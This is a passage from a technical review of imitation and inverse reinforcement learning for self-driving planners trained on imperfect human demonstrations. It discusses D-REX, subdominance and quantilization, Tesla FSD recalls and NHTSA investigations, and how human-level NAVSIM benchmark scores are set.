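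D-REX avoids human rankings by training a cloned policy, adding increasing amounts of random noise to its actions, and assuming that more noise means worse behaviour. This assumption is reasonable for learning to stay on the road, but it could reinforce a common bad habit. A clone of the recorded drivers would roll through 70% of stop signs. If random choices replaced half of its decisions, it would roll through only 60%, so D-REX would rank the policy that makes more full stops as worse.

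The original experiments with both methods used video games and simulated robots, not road traffic. Koev considers ranking and confidence weights unsuitable for driving, because mixed datasets lack quality labels and differences in style are often legitimate preferences. This objection is strong when one driver gives way more often than another, but weaker for faults that a program can detect. A program could use the rules behind *SinD 2.0* to rank a driver who stops at a red light above one who doesn't, and DriveDPO already ranks trajectories partly by their PDMS.

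Kim and colleagues point out that ranking can't help when two demonstrators are equally good overall but skilled at different things, for example when one merges well and the other handles junctions well.

### Learning from failures and criticism

Bad driving can also be useful if someone labels it as bad. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson proposed IRL from failure in 2016. Their method searches for a reward function under which the learned behaviour resembles the successful demonstrations and differs from the failed ones. Kim and colleagues note that failed demonstrations can reduce reward ambiguity. In driving, they could supply information that ordinary IRL often lacks, such as how bad a collision is.

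Failure labels have to separate the faulty driving from the good driving in the same recording. If a driver speeds, brakes smoothly and then runs a red light, marking the whole recording as a failure also penalizes the smooth braking. Automatic rules can mark the moment a car crosses the line on red, but they are less useful for judging whether a driver should have waited for a larger gap in traffic.

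*Test-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Scenario-Based Testing* (Fischer, Werling and colleagues) derives a cost function for automated vehicles from driving tests, so it doesn't need expert demonstrations. The engineer then has to write tests that cover what matters. If no test includes a cyclist, a planner can pass them all and still leave cyclists too little room.

A single label or weight also doesn't show what a driver did wrong. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead label each moment with a short text about progress, the quality of the action and how to correct it. They train a language model to predict these texts from the situation and the action. When they train the policy, they penalise actions that make the text describing the expert's action less likely.

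Yang and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks, including simulated parking, and report that it consistently did better than earlier methods. It needs a small set of expert demonstrations as well as the flawed ones. A program with hand-written rules generates the texts from measurements such as distances, so the designers still decide what counts as a good action. A good action is easier to define for parking, where the target position is known, than for deciding when to give way.

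### Rewards that allow for imperfect drivers

Kim and colleagues replace the assumption of random noise with a limit on how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible behaviour. They keep every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Each additional demonstrator can shrink this set but cannot enlarge it.

In a simple example, nine drivers stop fully at 30% of stop signs and a tenth always stops. The variable a is the reward for stopping minus the reward for rolling, on a scale from −1 to 1. An engineer allows each of the nine to fall short of the best possible average reward by up to 0.5, and the tenth by up to 0.05. If stopping is better, each of the nine falls short by 0.7a, so a can't exceed 0.71. If rolling is better, the tenth falls short by the size of a, so a can't be below −0.05. Adding ninety more drivers like the first nine would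 not change this range. Maximum-entropy IRL would instead pool the ten drivers, who together stop 37% of the time, and assign rolling a reward 0.53 higher than stopping.

The method still has to choose one reward from the range. Kim and colleagues pick the one that gives the demonstrators the largest average lead over a baseline policy that is supposed to be worse. If the baseline never stops, the chosen reward is 0.71, and the planner stops. If there is no natural baseline, they suggest one that acts at random. In this example, the ten drivers stop less often than the random baseline, which stops half the time, so the chosen reward is −0.05 and the planner rolls. The chosen reward therefore depends on the baseline as well as on the declared limits.

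Their main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator knew a single shortcut and ignored the others. They measured how far the truly best route fell short under the learned reward, where zero is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method and from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum-entropy IRL. Their method combined partial knowledge from demonstrators who were each far from optimal.

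Kim and colleagues also tested it on language models learning to use arithmetic tools, but not on driving. They acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results. Checking the results for a car would require a separate measure of good driving.

### Choosing a style in advance

Koev's thesis applies another approach to a simulated junction. The engineer chooses the driving style before training instead of asking a program to discover styles in the data. Two hand-written rewards define the options. One covers the car's own progress, speed, arrival and crashes, and the other rewards giving way and penalises forcing other cars to brake. An angle α combines them:

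R = cos α × (individual reward) + sin α × (social reward).

An angle of 0° gives an egoistic driver, 45° a prosocial one and 90° an altruistic one. Koev trains with IQ-Learn on the whole mixture of demonstrations, but adds a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the learned reward and a scaled version of R. The planner is meant to learn general driving skill from all the drivers, while the engineer chooses its social style.

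Three simulated drivers, one at each angle, provided equal shares of the demonstrations. Each attempt to cross the junction lasted at most 20 seconds and ended in an arrival, a collision or a timeout.

| Driver | Collisions | Arrivals | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic demonstrator | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Prosocial demonstrator | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| Altruistic demonstrator | 29% | 0% | 71% |
| Trained on the mixture, no chosen style | 18% | 23.6% | 58.4% |
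| Trained on the mixture, egoistic style | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| Trained on the mixture, prosocial style | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| Trained on the mixture, altruistic style | 11% | 1% | 88% |

The demonstrators arrived 41% of the time on average. Without a chosen style, the policy arrived less often and timed out about twice as often. It spent about half its time stationary, which probably also explains why it had fewer collisions. In a simpler grid version of the junction, the policy trained without a chosen style stopped before the crossing and never went across. Conflicting demonstrations can therefore produce a driver that is worse at getting across than most of the people it learned from.

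Choosing a style clearly changed the behaviour. The prosocial policy also had fewer collisions than the prosocial demonstrator, which Koev takes as evidence that the policy learned useful skills from the other two demonstrators. But the difference is only two percentage points, which is within the variation between runs.

The demonstrators crashed in at least a quarter of their attempts. Their reward may partly explain this, since the penalty for a crash was only twice the bonus for arriving. Knox and colleagues criticised similarly weak crash penalties. The test also favoured the method, because the two hand-written rewards that guided training had also produced the demonstrators. Nobody knows the rewards underlying real drivers' behaviour. Koev had planned to add deliberately dangerous driving to the mixture but ran out of time, so the experiments test conflicting styles but not how a dangerous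 minority would affect the learned reward.

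## Human driving habits in vehicles on public roads

A car that breaks a traffic law the way people do may be following a programmed rule, repeating a habit it learned from recordings of human driving, or making a mistake that only looks like a human habit. Each cause needs a different fix, but a bystander can't tell which one is responsible. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), is a useful case because Tesla replaced hand-written rules with a planner trained on human driving, and regulators at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined the software before and after the change.

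### A rolling stop that engineers wrote

In October 2020, Tesla released a version of FSD that could roll, without stopping fully, through junctions where every approach has a stop sign. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this. The function had to be switched on in the settings, and the car had to be approaching such a junction at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The software had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car stopped fully.

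Tesla's engineers programmed its cars to roll through stop signs in certain circumstances, and the recall report doesn't mention training data or a learned cost. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from this behaviour. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, the company recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the rolling stop with a software update. The fix was simple because the rolling stop was a separate function. When a neural network has learned a habit, engineers have to change the training or add a rule that overrides the network.

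Another recall a year later covered all 362,758 Teslas with the test version of FSD because the software could behave unsafely around junctions (Fortune, 2023). For example, the cars could fail to stop completely at stop signs or drive straight on from a turn-only lane. These examples don't show why the cars behaved this way. Tesla demonstrated its fully learned planner six months after this recall, so imitation of human drivers is not the obvious explanation.

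### Training on people who don't stop

According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, quoted in a blog post by Greenspun (2023), Tesla's engineers had written hundreds of thousands of lines of code containing rules such as stopping at red lights. They then began to add a neural network that chose a path based on what people had done in similar situations. The network did not work well until it had trained on at least a million video clips.

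Tesla aimed to copy drivers who were better than average. Employees graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". This should remove a lot of bad driving, but only what the graders recognise as bad. Many passengers would give five stars to a driver who rolls gently through an empty junction, so a common habit could survive the grading.

Musk demonstrated the new planner, FSD version 12, in a live video in August 2023. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports his claim that the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. At one junction the car slowed down but drove over the painted stop marking without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because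 regulators insisted on it.

These remarks are the clearest public link between a Tesla's behaviour and its training data, but they are company leaders' comments on unreleased software, not investigative findings. Kothari doesn't explain what the artificial training involved. Tesla may have searched its recordings for full stops, reused the few it had more often, generated artificial ones, or added a penalty for rolling through stops.

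The size of the problem depends on whether the 0.5% is a share of drivers or of stops. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* gives it as the share of drivers who stop completely at *all* stop signs. Most of the stops in Tesla's recordings could then be full ones. For example, if every driver stopped fully at 90% of signs, and each stop was independent of the others, only about 0.5% of drivers would stop fully at 50 signs in a row.

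Going by Kothari's wording, a million recorded approaches to a stop sign would contain only about 5,000 full stops. Each full stop would need 199 times the weight of a rolling stop for the two to count equally in training. In the earlier stop-sign calculation, the reward advantage of rolling would rise from 0.85 to about 5.3. Neither article gives the data behind the full-stop figure.

Giving rare full stops more weight could also teach a network to stop for other road users instead of the sign. People probably stop fully most often when another car or a pedestrian is in the way, so a network trained this way could still roll through an empty junction. Tesla would need examples of people stopping fully when nothing was coming, which are likely to be the rarest.

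A Teslarati article that draws on Isaacson's book mentions a federal study of whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy human habits that don't strictly follow the rules, such as creeping at stop signs.

### Red lights and opposing lanes

NHTSA opened an investigation of traffic violations under FSD on 7 October 2025, covering an estimated 2,882,566 cars. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed none. The table breaks down the main types of violation. Some complaints describe more than one type, so the rows can overlap.

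| Reported behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports under a federal reporting order | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a junction on red, or misreading or failing to stop fully for the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering or turning into opposing traffic, or crossing a double yellow line | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The total is about one incident for every 50,000 cars, but this is a poor measure of how often FSD breaks the law because many violations go unreported and some owners rarely use the software.

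Most of these reports don't resemble common human habits. People often speed or roll through stop signs, but few stop at a red light and then drive into the junction while it is still red. NHTSA says some of the cars appeared to do this. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that the software handled something about that junction badly, such as the position of its signals. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

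Imitation could still contribute, even if no recorded driver ever ran a red light. The planner that Bergamini and colleagues tested had learned to set off when the cars around it did. A planner with that shortcut could enter a junction on red when the next lane gets a green arrow. This is only a possible explanation, because NHTSA has not linked the violations to Tesla's training data or to a cost function.

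NHTSA asked Tesla for more information on 3 December. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, and its inquiry also covered railway crossings. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks how many miles the cars had driven with FSD engaged, which would allow a rate per mile to be calculated. For each crash, it requests a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and shows which signals the software detected, whether it read them correctly, and what it planned to do.

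That timeline could help separate two kinds of fault. If the software detected a red light and still planned to cross, the planner is at fault. If it classified the light as green, even a planner with a perfect cost function would have crossed. The distinction is less clear for a single network that turns video directly into a path, because the signal shown on the driver's screen may not be what determined the path.

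In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for causes, failure mechanisms and a description of the design, but not specifically for the training recordings or the weights of a cost function. Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to reply. As of November 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case or moved it to the next stage.

NHTSA's separate investigation into how FSD drives in poor visibility has advanced further, to an engineering analysis, which can precede a recall. But Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on that case's public page are fully redacted or contain Tesla's requests for redaction. If NHTSA handles the traffic-violation case the same way, outsiders may never learn what caused the violations, even if Tesla answers in full.

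### Speeding

Some speeding by Tesla's software comes from a setting. EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) quotes release notes for an October 2025 update: "The more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed." The update introduced the Mad Max profile, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry, the next one down. Within a day, users had posted videos of cars travelling more than 15 mph over the limit and rolling through stop signs. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* notes that Tesla first offered a mode with this name in 2018, before FSD was available, so the idea of an aggressive style predates the learned planner.

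The release notes show that Tesla chose the higher speeds, but not how the profile works. Engineers could have raised a speed cap, changed a weight in a cost function, or trained the network on different drivers for each profile. The rolling stops are harder to attribute because the quoted notes mention speed and lane changes but not stop signs. Rolling stops could be a side effect of giving travel time more weight, or a habit the network learned from drivers in a hurry.

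NHTSA asked Tesla about the mode. The agency said the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws (Carrier Management, 2025).

On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 cars and lists four incidents, with no crashes. The petitioner's evidence is three videos. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) puts the deadline for a decision at about 21 January 2027. NHTSA's summary gives no cause. If the allegation is true, the cars could have learned from people who speed past schools, but they could also have missed a sign or relied on a map with the wrong hours.

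Fatal crashes are even harder to interpret. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on when a Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed an 82-year-old man. The headline does not specify whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler product. The difference matters because FSD is meant to handle stop signs, while basic Autopilot only keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three further cases with the same ambiguity and note redactions in the federal records. Nobody can trace these crashes to recordings of human driving without knowing which system was on.

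In Europe, Tesla has published its own safety evidence to support approval under Article 39, an EU procedure for exempting new technology from existing vehicle rules. Its *Article 39* dashboard covers collision rates in North America, lane changes and test routes in six European cities, and Tesla claims that FSD is at least as safe as the alternatives in its comparison. Collision rates matter, but they are a poor measure of whether a car obeys the law, because a car can roll through a thousand empty junctions without hitting anything.

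### When caution leaves a car stuck

A planner can also give way too readily. On a 2026 earnings call, Musk said the biggest problem with operating the Robotaxis was "the car being scared to move" or getting stuck, according to the transcript in StationLM's *Tesla's Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. Similarly, in Motional's road trials, adding a safety filter to DriveIRL doubled the frequency of slow-driving reports.

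A large collision penalty in a planner's cost function can make a self-driving car too cautious. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian standing at the kerb. Giving way takes four seconds and adds 4 to the cost. Driving on adds the collision penalty multiplied by the predicted chance of a collision. With a penalty of 100, the car gives way if that chance is above 4%. With a penalty of 1,000,000, roughly what Knox and colleagues' calculation required for a realistic crash rate, it gives way if the chance is above four in a million. Forecasts of pedestrian behaviour are unlikely to be that accurate, so the car may stop for almost anyone near the road.

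If an automated car always stops for pedestrians, people could learn to take advantage of it. Stepping out in front of a human driver carries some risk that the driver won't stop. With the automated car, that risk largely disappears, and stepping out saves time. As more people do so, new recordings will include more cases of it. A forecast trained on those recordings will predict it more often, so the car will give way even sooner.

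A small increase in either caution or the number of people crossing can cause a large increase in waiting time. Suppose people cross in front of a stopped car at random moments, at an average rate of λ per second, and the car moves only if the next g seconds will be clear. Its average wait is

(exp(λg) − 1) / λ − g.

| Clear time the planner requires | Average wait, one person every 3 seconds | Average wait, one person every 1.5 seconds |
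|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2.2 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 13 seconds | 74 seconds |
| 9 seconds | 48 seconds | 9.9 minutes |

The middle column shows how long a cautious car waits if nobody changes their behaviour, and the right-hand column shows the wait if the car's caution encourages twice as many people to cross. At six seconds, doubling the number of people makes the wait more than five times as long.

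A human driver would usually edge forward until somebody lets the car through. Conditional forecasts could lead a planner to do the same, but they can also make it predict that people will give way when they won't. Reducing the weight on caution also gets the car moving, but the planner then accepts smaller gaps everywhere else.

Musk's remark is evidence of excessive caution, but it doesn't show that other people exploit that caution. A car can also get stuck because it can't reliably identify what its cameras pick up. A better test would compare how often pedestrians step out in front of automated and human-driven cars at the same crossing, and check whether they do it more as they get used to the automated ones. The car-following recordings that Wen and colleagues analysed show no sign of drivers crowding Waymo's cars, but a driver following an automated car has little to gain from its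 caution, unlike one who wants to cut in front.

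## Whether the human reward level is a stable target

A developer who worries about reward exploitation could train a planner only until its average reward reaches the demonstrated reward level. In the earlier example with three candidate trajectories, the planner would then average 3.00, like the human, which is 0.45 less than it could earn by always taking the best-scoring candidate. Stopping early is a sensible precaution if the learned reward is wrong, but otherwise the 0.45 is a real loss.

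### The case for stopping there

Optimising harder gives a planner more chances to find errors in its reward. When Xu and colleagues searched for trajectories that a learned scorer rated higher, one planner's benchmark result peaked after five rounds and then fell. People reach the human reward level by driving normally, so a planner can reach it without exploiting errors in the reward. The recordings don't show that acceptable driving can earn a much higher average reward. Abbeel and Ng also showed that a planner whose average features match the human's earns the same average reward, whatever weights the reward gives those features.

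Some planners already accept a reward level as an input. Li and colleagues built FlowR2A to generate trajectories for a requested PDMS, and it drives more cautiously when that score is lower. They request scores between 0.9 and 1.0, a range that includes the human average of about 0.95.

After FlowR2A generates trajectories for a requested score, though, a second network picks the one it rates highest. Choosing among 64 trajectories instead of generating one raised PDMS from 89.4 to 92.9 out of 100. Progress rose from 84.2 to 90.1, and the time-to-collision score rose from 94.7 to 96.0. Both PDMS scores are below the human level, so they suggest that optimisation can still help up to that level but don't show what happens beyond it.

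### Why the level is hard to pin down

A learned reward has no natural scale or zero point. Doubling the reward in the three-candidate example doubles the human level to 6.00, and adding 100 to the original reward raises it to 103, but the best trajectory stays the same. The human level is still usable if the developer measures the human and the planner under the same reward, but a percentage tolerance is not. If the developer accepts any planner within 5% of the human, the threshold under the original reward is 2.85, and a planner that always drives the slow trajectory C fails with about 1.5. After adding 100, the threshold is 97.85, and the same planner passes with about 101.5.

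A developer can avoid this by measuring what fraction of the reward gap between a poor baseline and the human the planner has closed. Rescaling or shifting the reward doesn't change that fraction, although the choice of baseline does. Adding a constant to the reward for every second causes a further problem if drives differ in length. If the constant is 1, a planner that takes 20 seconds longer than the human gets 20 extra points for being slow.

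Even with fixed units, a planner can match the human's total reward with a different mix of features. Suppose the reward is progress minus risk. A human with progress of 0.8 and risk of 0.2 gets 0.6, and so does a planner with progress of 1.0 and risk of 0.4. The planner reaches the human level while taking twice the risk. If the designers care twice as much about risk as the reward does, the human's driving is worth 0.4 to them and the planner's only 0.2. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't help, because matching the reward doesn't guarantee matching the features.

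The level is also an average over people who drive differently. Under the same reward, a hurried driver with progress of 1.0 and risk of 0.6 earns 0.4, and a careful driver with progress of 0.9 and risk of 0.1 earns 0.8. Their average is 0.6. A planner that stops there may drive much worse than the careful driver, even though that driver achieved 0.8 in the recordings.

Averaging over places has a similar effect. If people average 0.9 on quiet roads and 0.3 at busy junctions, and each makes up half of the recordings, the overall level is again 0.6. A planner could reach it by earning 1.0 on quiet roads and 0.2 at the junctions, where it would be worse than people. Setting a separate level for each kind of scene reduces this problem, but leaves fewer recordings for estimating each level.

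Some methods re-estimate the reward during training, so the human reward level changes too. In the earlier adversarial example, humans keep a long gap 80% of the time and tailgate the other 20%, and the reward depends on how the current policy's behavior differs from theirs. The table shows the average reward that humans and the policy each earn under the reward function at that point in training.

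| Policy keeps a long gap | Human's average reward | Policy's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 0.53 | −0.58 |
| 80% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 95% of the time | 0.14 | −0.09 |

The humans' average reward falls from 0.53 to 0 and then rises again, although their driving never changes. Under the reward in the last row, a planner aiming for the original 0.53 could reach it by tailgating about 45% of the time, more than twice as often as people do. The gap between the humans' average reward and the policy's is more informative, because here it reaches zero only when the policy drives like the humans. Abbeel and Ng's stopping rule is safer still, since it requires that the humans' average exceed the policy's by at most a small amount under every set of weights, not just the current one.

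### Doing at least as well under any weights

In 2007, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published a method that can outperform the demonstrator without being given the reward weights. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) describes its main assumption: the engineer knows the sign of each weight. The engineer must know that more progress is good and more risk is bad, but not how much either matters.

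The method treats learning as a game. The planner picks a policy, and an opponent then picks the weights that make the policy look worst compared with the human. With every feature written so that higher is better, the planner solves

max over policies of [min over w of w·(μ_P − μ_H)],

where μ_P and μ_H are the average features of the planner and the human, and the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. If the planner can copy the human exactly, it can always secure a result of zero. Any result above zero means that it beats the human's average whatever the true weights are, provided that the features cover what matters.

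The human in the earlier example has progress of 0.8 and risk of 0.2. The planner can drive riskily (progress 1.0, risk 0.4) or very cautiously (progress 0.75, risk 0). Neither is better than the human on both features. But driving riskily on 40% of trips and very cautiously on the rest gives average progress of 0.85 and average risk of 0.16, which is better than the human on both. The method would choose a mixture close to this one.

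This corrects the trade-off that isn't visible in the total reward, but only on average. The planner is still twice as risky as the human on 40% of its trips, and its caution on the rest doesn't make the passengers on those trips any safer.

### Comparing each feature with a margin

Subdominance, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares single trajectories. Each feature is a cost, so lower is better. For one planned trajectory and one demonstration, the subdominance is

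Σ max(0, α_k × (planner's cost k − human's cost k) + 1),

where the sum runs over the features k. A feature adds nothing to the sum if the planner beats the human on it by a margin of at least 1/α_k. Suppose the two costs are delay, defined as 1 minus progress, and risk, and α is 10 for both, so the margin is 0.1.

| Planner | Delay | Risk | Delay term | Risk term | Subdominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
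| Copies the human | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Faster but riskier | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Slightly better on both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two planners have the same total reward of 0.6, but subdominance ranks the riskier one below simple copying. Once a planner beats the human by the margin on one feature, improving that feature further doesn't help, so the planner can't offset a higher risk with more and more speed. This also removes much of the incentive to push a single feature to an extreme.

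Bad demonstrations have less influence as well, because a planner easily beats them and they then stop affecting its training. With the hurried and careful drivers from before, copying the careful one gives an average subdominance of 2, compared with 4 for copying the hurried one. The hurried driver still influences training on delay, because that driver has no delay at all. No planner can beat that by a margin, so the subdominance can't reach zero.

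The compromise then depends on the α values. If α is 50 for delay and stays at 10 for risk, copying either driver gives an average of 4. If α for delay is above 50, the hurried driver is the better one to copy. The learning program normally sets these values itself, but they act somewhat like the weights the method was meant to avoid.

### Driving that the demonstrator would accept

Shah and colleagues use subdominance to train policies by reinforcement learning. They start from Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, which holds that people facing hard decisions look for an acceptable option instead of the best one. A driver might accept any trip with a low enough cost, and that threshold might change with experience, tiredness or the weather. The researchers assume that the demonstration was acceptable to the person who gave it, and don't try to learn the threshold.

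If the subdominance is zero, the policy's trajectory has no higher cost than the demonstration on any feature. Its total cost is therefore no higher under any non-negative weights, so it meets any cost threshold that the demonstration met. This guarantee also holds when the cost function first applies an increasing function, such as a square, to each feature. It doesn't cover features missing from the list.

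Shah and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the share of new demonstrations for which the trained policy is acceptable. They count the demonstrations that the policy fails to beat by the margin on at least one feature. If it fails on 50 of 200, it should be acceptable for at least 75% of new demonstrations on average. The bound assumes that demonstrations are independent samples from one distribution, that training finds the minimum, and that the achievable features form a convex set. Recordings from one city would therefore not support a guarantee in another.

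None of the experiments involves driving, although the paper names self-driving as a motivation. The tasks are balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft and making three simulated robots move. For each task, an imperfect trained policy supplied 100 demonstrations. The values in the table are how often each method's trajectories matched or beat a demonstration on every feature, divided by how often a randomly chosen demonstration did. A value of 1 means the method did as well as another demonstration would.

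| Task | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | T-REX | Subdominance training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.19 | 2.24 | 0.04 | 2.64 |
| Spacecraft landing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Hopping robot | 0 | 6.40 | 0 | 1.63 |
| Running robot | 0 | 3.99 | 0 | 1.93 |
| Walking robot | 8.73 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |

Subdominance training is the only method in the table that stays above 1 on every task, though GAIL and behaviour cloning do much better on some. The pole task shows how optimising one learned reward can go wrong. T-REX earned an almost perfect 199 points, while the held-out demonstrations averaged 116, but it moved the cart sideways far more than the demonstrators did. A demonstrator who cared about that movement might have rejected the result.

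The results also show how much the features matter. One version, which learned its features from people's preferences between demonstrations, had the highest acceptability of any method on the spacecraft task, at 2.24, but its average true return was −269, against 113 for the demonstrations. The features used to judge acceptability evidently left out something important to the true score.

Non-experts who landed the spacecraft with a game controller averaged 173 points. The version of subdominance training shown in the table scored 193 after learning from their landings, while the other imitation methods all scored below zero. But four other versions of subdominance training scored between −487 and 6, so success with human demonstrations depended heavily on which version was used.

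### Sampling from the better part of human driving

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation without choosing a reward level. It starts with a distribution of human-like actions, ranks them by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to how often people choose it. It imitates people when q = 1, and as q nears zero, its behaviour approaches always choosing the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

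The method makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is for humans. For any cost that can't be negative, this gives

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × the human's expected cost.

Suppose people make a dangerous manoeuvre once in 10,000 choices, and the planner keeps the best tenth of actions. Even if the score ranks that manoeuvre first, the planner will make it at most once in 1,000 choices. A planner that always took the top-scoring action would make it whenever it was available. The bound holds however wrong the score is, which is its main advantage over a target based on the reward.

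Bakshi and Bose's safeguard of choosing at random among the top k of N candidates works the same way if the candidates come from a human-like policy. Choosing from the best 64 of 256 corresponds to q = 0.25, so the expected cost is at most four times the human's.

Quantilization gives little protection against common bad habits. If 70% of drivers roll through a stop sign and rolling scores higher than stopping, a planner that keeps the highest-scoring half of actions will always roll. This raises the rate of rolling from 70% to 100%, which is well within the permitted factor of two.

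The bound also weakens over a series of decisions. If a planner uses q = 0.5 for each of ten choices in a row, it can make a particular sequence up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as a human would. Applying the method once to a whole trajectory avoids this, but planners replace their trajectories several times a second. The human distribution also has to come from a network, and if that network overestimates the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre tenfold, the true limit is ten times as high as the developer thinks.

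### Scoring above people on NAVSIM

NAVSIM's hand-written score, PDMS, has a fixed scale, unlike a learned reward, whose units are arbitrary. Human drivers average 94.8 out of 100 on the standard test. *BLUE* (2026) explains that they lose almost all of the other points on progress, which the benchmark measures relative to a safe reference planner. A different reference planner would therefore change the human level.

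*FPD-Drive* (2026), from the car maker NIO and two universities, reports a PDMS of 95.5 for the larger version of its planner, the highest among the planners it compares. DriveZero, which learned without human demonstrations, matches the human score of 94.8.

| Driver | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 99.9 | 94.8 |
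| DriveZero | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 100 | 94.8 |
| FPD-Drive, larger version | 99.3 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 93.1 | 100 | 95.5 |

Under a rule that stopped training at the human level, DriveZero would count as finished, even though it scores worse than the human on all three safety measures and makes up for this with progress. Any planner that clearly beats the human must also rely on progress, since no other score has room for a meaningful gain.

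The safety differences matter even though they look small. The test has 12,146 scenes of four seconds each, or about 13.5 hours of driving. A collision score of 99.3 means at least about 85 at-fault collisions, or roughly one every ten minutes, which is too many to count as better than human driving.

This comparison is too harsh on the planners, however. Log replay favours the human because traffic moves as it did in the recording, so the human's path rarely leads to a collision. The benchmark's designers also screened the scenes. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that they described removing scenes where the human's PDMS was below 80, and easy scenes where holding a constant speed scored above 80. The paper found that the human still scored below 80 in 34 of the 103,288 training scenes.

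The human level therefore depends partly on which scenes the designers kept. Adding one scene with a human score of zero for every hundred in the test would lower the level from 94.8 to about 93.9, a drop larger than the best planners' lead. The level also varies within the test. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the scenes where the human scored below 85. The human average there was 82.3, mainly because the progress score fell to 60.1.

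A feature-by-feature comparison would catch DriveZero's trade, but it needs measures other than pass rates, because no planner can beat a perfect pass rate. A developer could use seconds to collision or metres from the road edge to check whether a planner leaves at least as much room as the human did.

Progress above the human level may not be an improvement. Human drivers may lose some progress to unnecessary hesitation and some to caution around hazards that the score doesn't count. PDMS can't distinguish between the two, and it leaves plenty of room for a planner to score above the human level. During training, *FPD-Drive* uses a teacher network that receives camera images from after the moment of planning and proposes 64 trajectories per scene. When the benchmark's evaluator picked among them, the average PDMS was 99.6.

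Closed-loop results give another reason for caution. The smaller version of FPD-Drive scores 94.9 on NAVSIM, just above the human. In HUGSIM, a simulator that generates new camera images as the car moves, it completed 55.3% of the route on average, which was the best result in the comparison but not human-level driving. The results are preliminary and the planner had no training in HUGSIM, so unfamiliar images may explain some of the failures. These failures would not show up in NAVSIM whatever their cause, because it tests only a single four-second plan.

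### When the human broke the rule

Human drivers do less well on EPDMS, mainly because of its lane-keeping test. Lian and colleagues report a human average of 90.3, with 87.4 for lane keeping. In scenes where the human scored below 80, the average was 50.0 and the traffic-light score was 70.4. A method that searches for improvements to the human's trajectory raised the average in those scenes to 60.8, so by this measure the humans could have driven better.

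Planners' scores are not directly comparable with the human score of 90.3, because EPDMS normally applies a human filter. If the human scores zero on a test in a scene, the planner gets full marks on that test, whatever it did. *SimWAM* (2026) lists the same human total of 90.3 but gives lane keeping as 100. The sub-scores in that row would combine to about 94.4, so the filter was probably applied to the lane-keeping figure but not to the total. With the filter applied to both, the human would probably score about four points higher than *CLOVER*, whose EPDMS of 90.4 is slightly above the listed human total.

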